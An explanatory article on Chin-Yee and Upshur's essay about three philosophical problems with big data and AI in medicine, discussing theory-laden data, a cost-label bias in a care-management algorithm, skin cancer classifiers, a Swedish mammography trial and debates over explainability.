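# Benjamin Chin-Yee and Ross Upshur, "Three Problems with Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Medicine"

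## The essay, its authors and how it has been cited

*Three Problems with Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* is a twenty-page essay in the philosophy of medicine by two Canadian physicians, Benjamin Chin-Yee and Ross Upshur. It appeared in March 2019 in *Perspectives in Biology and Medicine*, a Johns Hopkins University Press journal. It discusses the use of large data sets and learning algorithms to diagnose patients, predict the course of their illnesses and choose treatments. Chin-Yee and Upshur begin by complaining that, amid the enthusiasm for these tools, hardly anyone examines the philosophical assumptions behind them.

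The essay's claims below come from its abstract and opening lines. The fuller reasoning comes from two companion texts by the same authors, the journal article *Clinical judgement in the era of big data and predictive analytics* (2018) and *L’impact de l’intelligence artificielle sur le jugement clinique* (2020), a briefing for doctors and medical teachers.

The essay opens with the rapid growth in articles on AI in medicine. Researchers had trained some programs to find skin cancer and diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) in collections of images, and others to predict outcomes in cancer and cardiovascular disease.

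### The terms and the three problems

Big data means very large collections of records, images or measurements, often collected for another purpose, that researchers search for patterns. For example, a hospital keeps billing codes to get paid, and a researcher might search ten years of those codes for early signs of heart failure.

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of receiving it from a programmer. In the briefing, Chin-Yee and Upshur contrast it with older "expert systems", in which programmers wrote the logical rules themselves. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Each layer contains simple units that take in numbers from other units and pass on a signal once the input crosses a threshold. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, and these strengths store what the network has learned.

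To train the skin cancer network, researchers labelled each image in a bank as benign or malignant according to a biopsy, then adjusted the network until its answers matched the labels. This is supervised learning, which most medical applications used in 2020. It requires people to supply the labels and fix the possible answers in advance. Unsupervised learning groups similar cases without using labels. Researchers had used it to propose new classes of tumour from genetic data.

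Epistemology is the philosophical study of what counts as knowing something, and on what grounds. It covers questions such as whether a blood test gives good grounds for saying that a patient has a certain disease. Ontology is the philosophical study of what exists and what kinds of thing there are, including whether the name of a disease refers to one condition or several.

Chin-Yee and Upshur define clinical judgement as the reasoning and action by which a clinician reaches and conveys a diagnosis, prognosis or treatment for a particular patient. They concede that no definition is universally accepted, and they chose a broad one close to that of the medical ethicist Tristram Engelhardt. They prefer "judgement" to "reasoning" because it leaves room for values. Their definition includes conveying the conclusion, so a program that names the right disease has done only part of the job.

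With those terms in hand, the three problems in the Chin-Yee and Upshur abstract are short to state:

1. The epistemological-ontological problem is that big data and measurement are theory-laden, meaning that they depend on prior assumptions about what to measure and how to classify it.
2. The epistemological-logical problem is that algorithms have inherent limitations, which raise doubts about their reliability and their interpretability (how far a person can understand why a model gave a particular output).
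3. The phenomenological problem is that human experience, as the person who has it lives it, does not reduce to quantitative data.

Chin-Yee and Upshur use the words "inherent" and "irreducibility", which make their thesis stronger than a list of early difficulties. If they are right, money could not remove these three problems as it could a shortage of data or computing power, though good practice might contain them.

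Chin-Yee and Upshur want people to consider the three problems before big data and AI tools enter clinical care, but their abstract does not ask hospitals to refuse the tools. Their stated aim is to open "a critical dialogue" that would lead to more robust evaluation and to forms of care that serve clinicians and patients better.

### What the authors had written before

Chin-Yee was at the start of a medical career when the essay appeared, and was still a resident physician at the University of Toronto in January 2020. Chin-Yee had also earned a medical degree and a master's in the history and philosophy of science there. Western University, in London, Ontario, now lists Chin-Yee as an assistant professor in pathology and laboratory medicine, in medicine and in philosophy. Chin-Yee specialises in haematology, the medicine of blood. According to Western's page, Chin-Yee is still working on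 a doctoral thesis at Cambridge about conceptual and ethical issues in precision oncology, which fits cancer treatment to the biology of the individual tumour.

Upshur, the senior of the two authors, was a professor of family medicine and public health at Toronto, held a chair in clinical public health and, by 2020, was associate director of the Lunenfeld-Tanenbaum Research Institute. Upshur was also the sole author of *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning and the potential impacts*, a briefing for the College of Family Physicians of Canada dated May 2019, the same year as the essay.

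Chin-Yee and Upshur had been publishing together since at least 2015, when they wrote about what doctors can learn from the philosopher of history R. G. Collingwood. They published a handbook chapter on clinical judgement in 2016 and an article on biological function and the definition of disease in 2017. Chin-Yee had also written alone, in 2014, about underdetermination (evidence fitting more than one conclusion) in evidence-based medicine. None of this work was about AI. They seem to have come to machine learning as a new case of an old argument over how far medicine should rely on numbers.

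In the 2018 article, Chin-Yee and Upshur contrast data-driven, mathematical approaches to clinical judgement with narrative, virtue-based ones. They find a tension between the two and argue for a pluralism that draws on both. They maintain that narrative, virtue-based reasoning will remain indispensable however good the predictions get.

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* that judgement supported by a mathematical model beats judgement without one, because unaided reasoners have so many biases. The evidence-based medicine movement of the 1990s also favoured the statistical approach and gave doctors many risk scores and decision rules. On the other side, writers such as Kathryn Montgomery, in *How Doctors Think*, hold that the central skill of medicine is practical wisdom, the flexible capacity to work out the best thing to do when the relevant knowledge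 depends on context. Narrative approaches also belong on this side, since they treat the patient's story of the illness as something for the doctor to interpret, not merely to search for symptoms.

To support the claim that medicine already mixes the two, Chin-Yee and Upshur cite the Wells score, a standard evidence-based checklist for estimating the risk of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). One item is subjective. The doctor judges whether an embolism is at least as likely as any other diagnosis, and a yes adds points.

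It's a good example, but it doesn't settle much. A follower of Meehl could accept it and draw the opposite conclusion, since the hunch is just one of the weighted items that the formula combines. The pluralist needs to show that somebody must also decide when the score applies and what to do with the result for a particular patient. The briefing has support for this from David Sackett, a pioneer of evidence-based medicine, who wrote with colleagues in 1996 that outside evidence can inform individual expertise but never replace it, because it takes expertise to decide whether the evidence applies to the patient at all.

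### A friendlier version for doctors

AMS Healthcare, a Canadian charity with a long interest in medical education and the history of medicine, sponsored the briefing as the first in a series on new technologies in health care. It summed up the message for English readers in *The impact of artificial intelligence on clinical judgment*, writing that AI will probably support physicians' judgement without replacing it.

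Chin-Yee and Upshur's argument has three steps. The first is that machine learning continues ordinary statistics. They quote the data scientists Andrew Beam and Isaac Kohane, who call it a natural extension of traditional methods, not a magic device for turning data into gold. It is more automatic and works on a larger scale, but it follows the same principles as other mathematical analysis. Doctors have used risk scores for decades, and the new tools have a similar purpose.

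The essay's second step is a survey of medical AI at the time. Most of the celebrated systems had not left the research setting. US regulators had approved a few, including one that detects diabetic retinopathy and another that looks for strokes on CT scans. Laboratories had gone further, with less publicity. Some used image recognition to read bacterial growth on culture plates, and haematology laboratories used neural networks to sort blood cells. Most doctors accept an automated blood count without question, but when a count looks wrong or conflicts with the rest of the case, a technologist or specialist checks the sample under a microscope. Every application in the survey did a narrow job, usually at some distance from the patient, and needed a person to interpret the result before it could affect care.

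The last step of the argument relies on the broad definition of clinical judgement. Explaining a diagnosis, or fitting a treatment plan to someone with several illnesses and a difficult home life, is hard to turn into an algorithm, so the conclusion is that AI should support clinical judgement rather than replace it.

The authors were prudent to limit their forecast to "current" technologies and ways of working. Their evidence comes from programs that read one kind of image or sort one kind of cell, and the language models that now hold conversations with patients came later. The forecast also follows partly from their definition of judgement, which includes talking with the patient and so rules out any program that only reads images. Their claim about laboratories is stronger because it rests on what technologists and doctors do when a machine's answer doesn't fit.

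The briefing clearly differs in tone from the essay. In the essay's abstract, Chin-Yee and Upshur write of a "movement" with unexamined assumptions. In the briefing, they try to move past the quarrel between enthusiasts and critics, faulting enthusiasts for far-fetched scenarios and critics for stirring up fear that machines will replace doctors. They even express some hope that AI might take over routine mental work and leave doctors more time to listen. They don't count on it, because electronic medical records were also supposed to make work more efficient, and researchers later documented burnout among physicians and harm to the doctor-patient relationship.

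The difference is also partly one of substance. If machine learning is an extension of statistics, many of its faults are old, as Chin-Yee and Upshur say. Skewed patient samples and the difficulty of predicting a complex system's future from its past trouble every field that uses statistics. The special danger with AI is that excitement about it makes people forget this. Read alongside the briefing, the essay's second problem seems more a reminder about algorithms in general than a charge against AI. The one new problem is that doctors cannot always see how a deep network gets from its inputs to its output.

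The two texts also differ on timing. The essay calls for reflection before these tools enter care, while the briefing, less than a year later, describes their deployment as already well under way.

### Citations

By November 2025, an online philosophy index listed 15 works that cite the essay. The full number is likely higher, since such an index probably misses much of the medical literature.

The earliest of the citing papers, *Science at Warp Speed* (2020), is about the rush to publish during the COVID-19 pandemic, not AI. It uses a study that the *Lancet* had recently retracted to show what can go wrong, then argues that science can be both fast and careful if it has proper governance and the money to pay for it. Chin-Yee and Upshur's essay appears in the reference list beside two pieces from a 2017 symposium on the ethics and epistemology of big data, which suggests that it was cited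 as background on the trustworthiness of large data sets rather than as a target for criticism.

*A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning* (McCradden, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is closer to the essay's concerns. It discusses what research ethics oversight, the system that protects people who take part in medical studies, should contribute when hospitals introduce machine learning into patient care. Its reference list includes the essay, as well as reporting guidelines for clinical trials of AI and studies of bias in medical algorithms. These guidelines and studies are the literature of "robust evaluation" that Chin-Yee and Upshur had asked for, but the listing alone does not show that the essay shaped the framework.

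The third case is a citation that adds little to the essay's argument. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, review an industry that has drawn more than $100 billion in investment, while about 90% of the drug candidates that enter clinical development still fail to win approval. In a passage on academic critiques, they go through the three problems in the essay's order and agree with all of them, but don't argue for them or test them against a case. They also repeat a sentence of the abstract word for word, with a citation but no quotation marks.

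Where Khairil and colleagues change the wording, they also change the claims. In the abstract, Chin-Yee and Upshur write of "issues of reliability and interpretability", which leaves open how reliable any given algorithm is. Khairil and colleagues conclude that such issues make algorithms "unreliable to a point". The third problem rests on the claim that experience is irreducible to numbers, which is compatible with measuring it. A patient can rate pain from nought to ten, and the rating can be useful even though it leaves something out. Khairil and colleagues write instead that human experience "is not quantifiable", which would rule out such a rating.

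They also do not explain in that passage how the third problem relates to finding drugs. Chin-Yee and Upshur were writing about the care of patients, whereas a program that screens molecules does not deal with patients.

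## The first problem: medical data depend on theory

Chin-Yee and Upshur call the theory-ladenness of data an epistemological-ontological problem, and high blood pressure shows why both terms apply. A doctor has to make the epistemological assumption that a reading in the clinic is good evidence of the patient's usual pressure. Whether high blood pressure is a disease or just the upper end of a range that includes everyone is an ontological question.

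Blood pressure also illustrates the points at which assumptions enter a medical dataset:

- Somebody decides what to measure. A clinic records the pressure in the patient's arm during the visit, but usually not the pressure at three in the morning.
- Somebody decides how to classify the readings. With a cut-off of 140, a patient at 139 has normal pressure and a patient at 141 has high pressure, though the two are hardly different.
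- Developers who train a model on the records choose a label, meaning the outcome that the model must predict. They could choose strokes, hospital admissions for stroke or the cost of treating strokes, and each would pick out somewhat different patients.
- The records cover only the people who came. Someone who can't take time off work for a check-up may have dangerously high pressure and no reading at all.

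None of these choices is a mistake in itself, since a clinic has to record something and leave the rest out.

### The claim that data can replace theory

Anderson (2008) gave the best-known statement of the opposite view in *The End of Theory*, an article in *Wired*, where he was then editor in chief. He argued that with enough data, scientists could stop building and testing models, because "correlation is enough." Google ranked web pages by the links to them, without any account of why one page was better than another, and Anderson thought science could work the same way.

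Anderson's main scientific example was the geneticist Craig Venter, who had sequenced DNA from seawater and air and discovered thousands of unknown species. Venter could say almost nothing about what these organisms looked like or how they lived. All he had for each one was a sequence unlike any other in the database. He didn't need a theory of how the organisms lived to count an unmatched sequence as a new species, but he did need a theory of what a species is, including the belief that species differ in their DNA and some idea of how much.

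In *Big data need big theory too*, Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield (2016) reply to this sort of claim with biology and medicine in mind. They point out that physicists needed petabytes of data to find the Higgs boson, but theory guided the search. They also concede to Anderson that prediction without understanding is possible. Coveney once used big-data methods to predict how long cement slurries take to thicken, and the method became a commercial product, but it didn't help him understand why cement thickens.

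Coveney and colleagues think "blind" data gathering happens, and they object to it. The thesis of theory-ladenness is stronger, because it implies that nobody gathers data blindly and that researchers who claim to have no assumptions haven't noticed the ones they have.

### An algorithm that predicted costs

A US system for allocating extra care shows the effect an unnoticed assumption can have. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined the system. The study appeared in October 2019, seven months after Chin-Yee and Upshur's essay, so this example is not from the essay.

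American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools are used on about 200 million people a year.

The algorithm in the study used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs, to produce a risk score for the following year. It did not use race. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients with scores in the top 3% were automatically put forward for the programme. Primary care doctors received a prompt to consider enrolling patients with scores above the 55th percentile.

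Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial algorithm closely, but this team had the algorithm's inputs and scores, the outcome its developers had trained it to predict, and the patients' health records. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white, using data from 2013 to 2015. If the score measured need equally well in both groups, Black and white patients with the same score should have been about equally sick.

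At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a programme without this gap. They repeatedly replaced a white patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on patients' actual illnesses, which would not be available to an algorithm in advance, so the result shows how large the gap was but doesn't predict what a better algorithm would achieve.

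The cause was the label the developers had trained the algorithm to predict, which was how much a patient would cost. Health systems used that prediction as a guide to how much care the patient needed. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover can't be the reason. Drawing on earlier research, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other reasons, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

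To test the effect of the label, they trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what each predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
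| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group then accounted for somewhat less of the spending and more of the illness, which arguably better suits the purpose of a care programme.

Doctors could choose which referred patients to enrol, but they did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so these figures don't reflect clinical judgement alone. They still give reason to doubt that a doctor at the end of the process will catch a bad assumption made at the start.

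### A bad label or a general problem?

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the work on 3,695,943 patients from its national data and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

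This counts against Anderson's position. Data from nearly 3.7 million patients did not fix the problem, because more cost records still show only what was spent. No one could have found the bias without some idea of health that was separate from spending.

The support for Chin-Yee and Upshur is more limited, because replacing a poorly chosen label gave much better results with no change to the training method. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that biases of this sort can be fixed. A sceptic could say that the developers chose one label carelessly, and that we can't conclude anything about data in general from their mistake.

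But the better label also depends on assumptions. A simple count of chronic conditions gives a mild illness the same weight as a severe one. The count relies on diagnosis codes, so it misses undiagnosed illness. If Black patients get less care, it probably understates their illness too. The programme also assumes that the sickest patients will benefit most from extra care, which Obermeyer and colleagues describe as an assumption that health systems make.

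The case therefore illustrates the general thesis that every label includes a view of what matters. It also counts against the more pessimistic idea that dependence on theory must ruin the result. But one example can't establish that thesis, which needs a philosophical argument.

### The theory-free ideal

Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, uses "theory-free ideal" for the belief that science should minimise or even eliminate theory. Andrews argues that nobody can live up to this ideal, drawing first on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. However many sunrises people have seen, they cannot be certain of another tomorrow. Anyone who generalises from past cases to new ones, which philosophers call induction, has to assume something that the cases don't contain. People even need a concept of a sunrise to count several mornings as examples of the same thing. Machine learning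 also generalises in this way, so Andrews concludes that it needs such assumptions too.

The "no free lunch" theorems are a mathematical version of this point. Averaged over all possible learning problems, with each equally likely, no learning algorithm does better than any other on unseen cases. An algorithm succeeds in practice because its built-in preferences, perhaps for smooth curves over jagged ones, suit the patterns in the data. Andrews admits that reading philosophy into the theorems takes some licence. A preference for smooth curves is also very different from a theory of kidney disease, and this difference matters in the dispute below.

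Andrews then compares a success with a failure. The success is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Its designers built in a lot of biology. For instance, they supplied it with comparisons between related proteins, and during training they penalised shapes that violated the geometry of chemical bonds.

One failure involves a popular method for sorting cells by the activity of their genes. Researchers compress data with a huge number of dimensions into a two-dimensional plot and look for clusters, and they recommend the method as free of human preconceptions. When the computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tried it on a shape they already knew, the shape was unrecognisable in the plot, which also contained groupings that did not exist in the original.

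This comparison is suggestive but not quite fair. AlphaFold's designers could check their predictions against protein structures that other scientists had determined by experiment, while researchers who plot cells often have no known answer to check against. If all data analysis depends on theory, the cell plots do too, so dependence on theory can't by itself explain why AlphaFold succeeded. Andrews's better point is that AlphaFold's designers worked openly with their assumptions, so that they and others could test them.

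Hidden assumptions can also do harm outside science. In *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) discuss two researchers who claimed their model could detect criminality from Chinese identity photographs without the biases of human observers. The model reportedly picked out people who had been arrested. The researchers had used arrest in place of crime, much as the care-management algorithm used cost in place of need. When researchers present such a model as neutral, people are less likely to ask whether the substitution is reasonable.

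### What counts as theory

In their August 2025 preprint *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini say that machine learning need not depend on theory at every stage. They use "theory" to mean knowledge of the field where people will use the model, including the field's vocabulary, working assumptions and laws. For a model of heart disease, theory includes cardiology but not statistics.

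Termine and colleagues agree that theory gets into the data. People who curate a biological database sort it under headings that biologists find useful, and a model trained on the database inherits those headings. Termine and colleagues call this "theory-infection". They also agree that scientists need theory to use a finished model. They disagree about the stage in between, when engineers build the model. They call this stage "theory-indifferent", meaning that engineers may draw on knowledge of the field but don't have to.

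Their argument is based on how models are trained. Training reduces a measure of error, such as the average gap between a model's predictions and the right answers, and it works the same way whether the model predicts cancer risks or incomes. Choosing the inputs used to take expertise. For example, researchers who wanted to predict psychiatric disorders from brain scans measured the thickness of the cortex because neuroscience suggested it was relevant. A deep network can work from the raw pixels instead. Termine and colleagues imagine an engineer who takes a network that finds signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and retrains it to find arthritis in knee scans. The engineer may have to adjust some settings but doesn't need any knowledge of knees.

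They liken such models to what philosophers of science call phenomenological models, which fit a formula to measurements without proposing a mechanism. (The word doesn't refer here to lived experience, the subject of the essay's third problem.) They contrast these with the standard model of an epidemic, which divides a population into people who can catch the disease, people who have it and people who can no longer catch it. Its equations come from knowledge of how infections spread. By their account, conventional modelling depends more on theory than machine learning does.

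Much of the dispute is over what the word "theory" covers. Before the engineer could retrain the network, somebody had to decide which knees had arthritis. Andrews counts such decisions as theory in machine learning, taking "theory" to mean any prior conception of the thing under study and "machine learning" to include framing the problem and preparing the data. Termine and colleagues can agree that the decision was necessary but treat it as part of the data, settled before anyone starts building the model.

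The care-management algorithm fits either description. Obermeyer and colleagues changed the label but not the training method, which fits Termine and colleagues' description. But Obermeyer and colleagues also call the label perhaps the most important decision in developing a prediction algorithm, and say that producing a good one takes deep understanding of the field. For medicine, it seems more sensible to count the label as part of building the model, because a hospital uses the whole product. Termine and colleagues also judge a model by its accuracy on new data of the same kind as the training data. The care-management algorithm predicted costs well, and a model can pass that test and still fail at a new hospital.

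Even so, the preprint by Termine and colleagues corrects the easy mistake of assuming that because developers cannot avoid theory, they ought to use more of it. Termine and colleagues think that attention should go to whether developers ought to use more theory, and they leave that question open.

### A feature of all science

If theory-ladenness were a defect, conventional clinical research would have it too. The designers of a drug trial decide who may take part, what to measure and what counts as recovery. Andrews goes further and argues that data can serve as evidence only because people interpret them using concepts and background knowledge. A blood pressure reading, for example, is useful only because doctors know what the cuff responds to and why it matters.

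So Chin-Yee and Upshur's first problem doesn't set AI apart from the rest of medicine. The more practical difference with big data is in who collects the data and why. The designers of a trial usually collect data to answer their own question and can set out their choices in a protocol for others to criticise. People who build machine-learning models, as Andrews observes, often work with data that others have already collected and interpreted. Insurers keep cost records to pay bills, and the records are good enough for that. The developers of the care-management algorithm used them to help decide who should get a nurse, and it took outsiders with unusual access to find out what had gone wrong.

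## The second problem: whether an algorithm is reliable and can be explained

Even when developers choose a sensible label, their model may fail on new patients or work in a way nobody can explain. In their abstract, Chin-Yee and Upshur treat both as parts of an epistemological-logical problem, which they trace to the "inherent limitations of algorithms". The logical part is presumably the inference from past cases to a new one, which can go wrong however carefully a computer carries it out. The epistemological part is whether a doctor has good grounds for believing the result.

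Reliability and interpretability don't always go together. Anyone can understand the rule "biopsy every mole wider than six millimetres", but it would miss small cancers and send many people with harmless moles for a biopsy. A deep network might do much better without anyone knowing how.

### A network trained on photographs of skin

In *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (2017), Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues describe the standard example of the skin cancer programs mentioned in the essay's opening lines. They took a Google network already trained to sort about 1.28 million photographs into 1,000 categories of object. They removed its final layer, which did the sorting, and retrained the rest on images of skin, so that the network could reuse much of what it had learned about pictures in general.

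The full collection had 129,450 images covering 2,032 diseases, which the team grouped into 757 classes for training. Given a new photograph, the network produces a probability for each class. Adding up the probabilities of the malignant classes gives the probability of cancer.

In the briefing, Chin-Yee and Upshur write that the training labels came from biopsies, but only some did. Many images came from online collections that dermatologists had labelled, not always with a biopsy, so the network partly learned to reproduce dermatologists' judgements. For the final test, Esteva and colleagues used only images with a biopsy result.

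At least 21 dermatologists looked at the test images and decided whether to biopsy or treat each growth, or to reassure the patient. Esteva and colleagues compared their answers with the network's on sensitivity, the share of cancers that a test catches, and specificity, the share of harmless growths that it correctly clears. Lowering the probability at which the network flags a growth as cancer increases sensitivity but reduces specificity. Most of the dermatologists did worse than the network, which could match each one's specificity while catching more cancers.

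Esteva and colleagues called for the network to be tested in real clinical settings and did not claim that it was ready for use there. They also acknowledged that dermatologists rely on more than a picture of one growth.

### From stored images to new patients

Neural networks have a reputation for robustness. If part of a network fails, its performance tends to decline gradually, while an old rule-based program could stop working after losing a single line of code. But Chin-Yee and Upshur point to studies in which slight changes in the position or orientation of an image led to radically different results. An algorithm may not allow for a slight rotation in a scan that an experienced radiologist would easily recognise.

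Esteva and colleagues prepared for this by rotating, cropping and flipping their training images at random. That probably helps with rotation, but engineers can only prepare for the changes they think of. The team suggested putting the network on phones, but they removed blurry and distant shots from the test images, so the results are weak evidence of how it would handle a hurried snapshot.

Chin-Yee and Upshur report that diagnostic algorithms tend to do worse in prospective tests, which use patients as they arrive, than in retrospective tests, which use stored cases with known outcomes. This sometimes happens even at the hospital where the algorithm passed its retrospective test.

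One reason they give is that it is hard to predict a complex system's future from its past. Last year's rule may no longer fit after a hospital buys a new scanner, or after a public campaign brings in hundreds of worried people with harmless moles. Hume questioned whether past sunrises justify expecting one tomorrow. That question matters much more in practice for medicine, because hospitals change often.

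The usual check is external validation, which means testing a model on patients from a place or time other than those it was built on. Esteva and colleagues used a weaker safeguard, keeping images of the same growth from appearing in both training and testing. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* lists their test as internal and retrospective. Other researchers could not easily do an external check themselves because, as *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* points out, the team had neither released its data nor tried the network on a public benchmark.

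Experts in an interview study, *Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support*, also doubted that a system developed on one database would be valid everywhere, including in smaller or specialised hospitals. Chin-Yee and Upshur expect that some tools will only be useful locally. That seems acceptable as long as nobody markets them as universal.

### Why the same test can mean different things

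A test can keep the same sensitivity and specificity in a new clinic and still mislead the doctors there. Suppose both are 90%. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients as the disease becomes rarer. In the top row, the disease is about as common as carcinoma was in one of Esteva and colleagues' comparisons (65 of 135 images).

| Patients with the disease | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
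|---|---|---|---|
| 480 (48%) | 432 | 52 | 89% |
| 100 (10%) | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 20 (2%) | 18 | 98 | about 16% |

In every row the test gives the right answer for 900 of the 1,000 patients, so a developer could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. But when 2% of the patients have the disease, five out of six people who get an alarm don't have it, because the tenth of healthy patients who get a false alarm far outnumber the sick.

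This is ordinary probability and applies equally to blood tests. It matters for AI because researchers often test image-reading algorithms on collections with a much higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see. To judge how likely a positive result is to be correct, a doctor needs to know how common the disease is among the clinic's own patients, as well as the published sensitivity and specificity.

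### A randomised trial in breast screening

In their briefing, Chin-Yee and Upshur blamed the slow adoption of medical AI on a lack of prospective validation. A large Swedish trial of breast screening has since provided some. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in January 2026.

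Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system first assessed each mammogram to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 12% fewer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it), but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse. The data were compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so AI met that standard.

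Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and that difference was significant. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

An earlier report on the same trial, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), gives the counts behind these percentages: 338 cancers among 1,110 women called back for more tests in the AI group, and 262 among 1,027 in the control group. So about 30% of call-backs found cancer with AI, compared with 26% without. The radiologists in the AI group also did 44.2% fewer readings.

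Those call-backs were correct more often than the alarms in the bottom row of the table, even though breast cancer was much rarer, at about 8 cases per 1,000 women. This was because specificity was high. At 90% specificity, the AI group would have had more than 5,000 false alarms instead of 772.

The trial is good evidence against the worry that AI does well only on stored images. Radiologists used a finished product on new patients, at the real frequency of the disease, and the results remained good. But the trial tested radiologists working with AI, not AI alone, and it covered one version of one program at four sites in southwest Sweden. A hospital with different scanners or a different population would still need to test the program there.

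It is also not yet clear how much the extra detection helped. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, judging by the rates. Standard screening might have found some of the other 65 or so at a later round, and some may never have caused harm. Chance could also explain part of the difference between 76 and 11.

### Whether doctors owe patients an explanation

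None of these results explains why the system marked a particular spot on a particular mammogram. Chin-Yee and Upshur quote Geoffrey Hinton, a leading deep learning researcher, on why such explanations are hard to get. A deep network uses a huge number of weak regularities in its data, and the meaning of each internal feature depends on many others, so there is usually no short list of reasons to extract.

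Esteva and colleagues plotted their network's internal representation of the test images in two dimensions and found that images of the same disease clustered together. This suggests that the network had learned something relevant to disease, but the plot wouldn't help a patient who wanted to know why one mole looked dangerous.

Chin-Yee and Upshur think patients are entitled to such an answer. They say clinicians have a fundamental ethical responsibility to explain the reasons for a decision and the basis for their interpretation of a patient's illness. They acknowledge the objection that a doctor's intuition is also a black box, but reply that it is disputed whether the two kinds of opacity are alike, and that humans are responsible for their decisions, which is not true of AI, at least for now.

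The point about responsibility doesn't settle much. A doctor who orders a biopsy on a network's advice is still responsible for the biopsy, but may struggle to explain to the patient why it should be done.

The philosopher Alex John London made the opposing case in 2019. According to Funer's summary in *The Deception of Certainty* (2022), London argues that medicine knows too little about causes to make explanation a general requirement. Doctors prescribed aspirin for many years with little idea of how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium, a treatment for mood disorders. Some treatments that had a convincing causal explanation turned out not to work. Doctors' own judgements are often hard to explain too. London concludes that people should worry less about explaining AI and more about testing its accuracy.

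Funer answers that even if a doctor reached a view by instinct, the patient can ask for reasons and judge whether they make sense. The patient can't do this with an opaque system. This matters most when a doctor disagrees with the system, because she can't compare reasons with it as she could with another doctor. She can only weigh her own reasons against its record of accuracy.

Funer also argues that many medical decisions depend on values as well as facts. Whether to continue life support, for example, depends partly on what the patient considers a life worth living. If a system's recommendation already includes a weighting of survival against quality of life, the doctor and patient need to be able to see it. Funer therefore proposes that the more serious the decision, the more interpretability should count.

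The argument about values is the stronger of the two. People often make up respectable reasons for a decision after they've made it, so a doctor's explanation may not be the real one. But a hidden preference for longer life over comfort is a problem even if the system predicts survival perfectly, and London's accuracy tests wouldn't reveal it.

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch grant that AI will become more accurate than doctors. Doctors would then have a duty to follow it, unless something outweighed that duty. They imagine a patient called Mary, for whom a highly accurate network estimates a 92% risk of an aggressive breast cancer. In a second version of the case, the network ranks removal of both breasts far above the hormone treatment she would prefer. Her doctor can tell her about side effects but not why the network ranks the treatments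 as it does. Bjerring and Busch conclude that she can't make a properly informed choice.

Chin-Yee and Upshur have two replies to London. When a doctor doesn't understand a blood test, some other expert usually does, whereas nobody understands the inner workings of a black-box network. And even when nobody knows how a drug works, the doctor can still tell the patient who took part in the trials and what happened to them. A network might rely on a jumble of hundreds of facts, including hair colour, coffee consumption and holidays in Italy, that would mean nothing to anyone.

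The contrast between AI and drugs is less convincing now that there are trials of AI. A Swedish doctor can tell a woman that about 53,000 women had AI-supported screening, that their median age was about 54 and that it caught more cancers than usual screening. Bjerring and Busch expect a doctor to have the same sort of information about a poorly understood drug. The doctor can't say why the system marked this woman's scan, but doctors often can't say why lithium should work for a particular patient either. Mary's case is harder because she has to decide whether to have both breasts removed. This supports Funer's proposal more than a general rule against black boxes.

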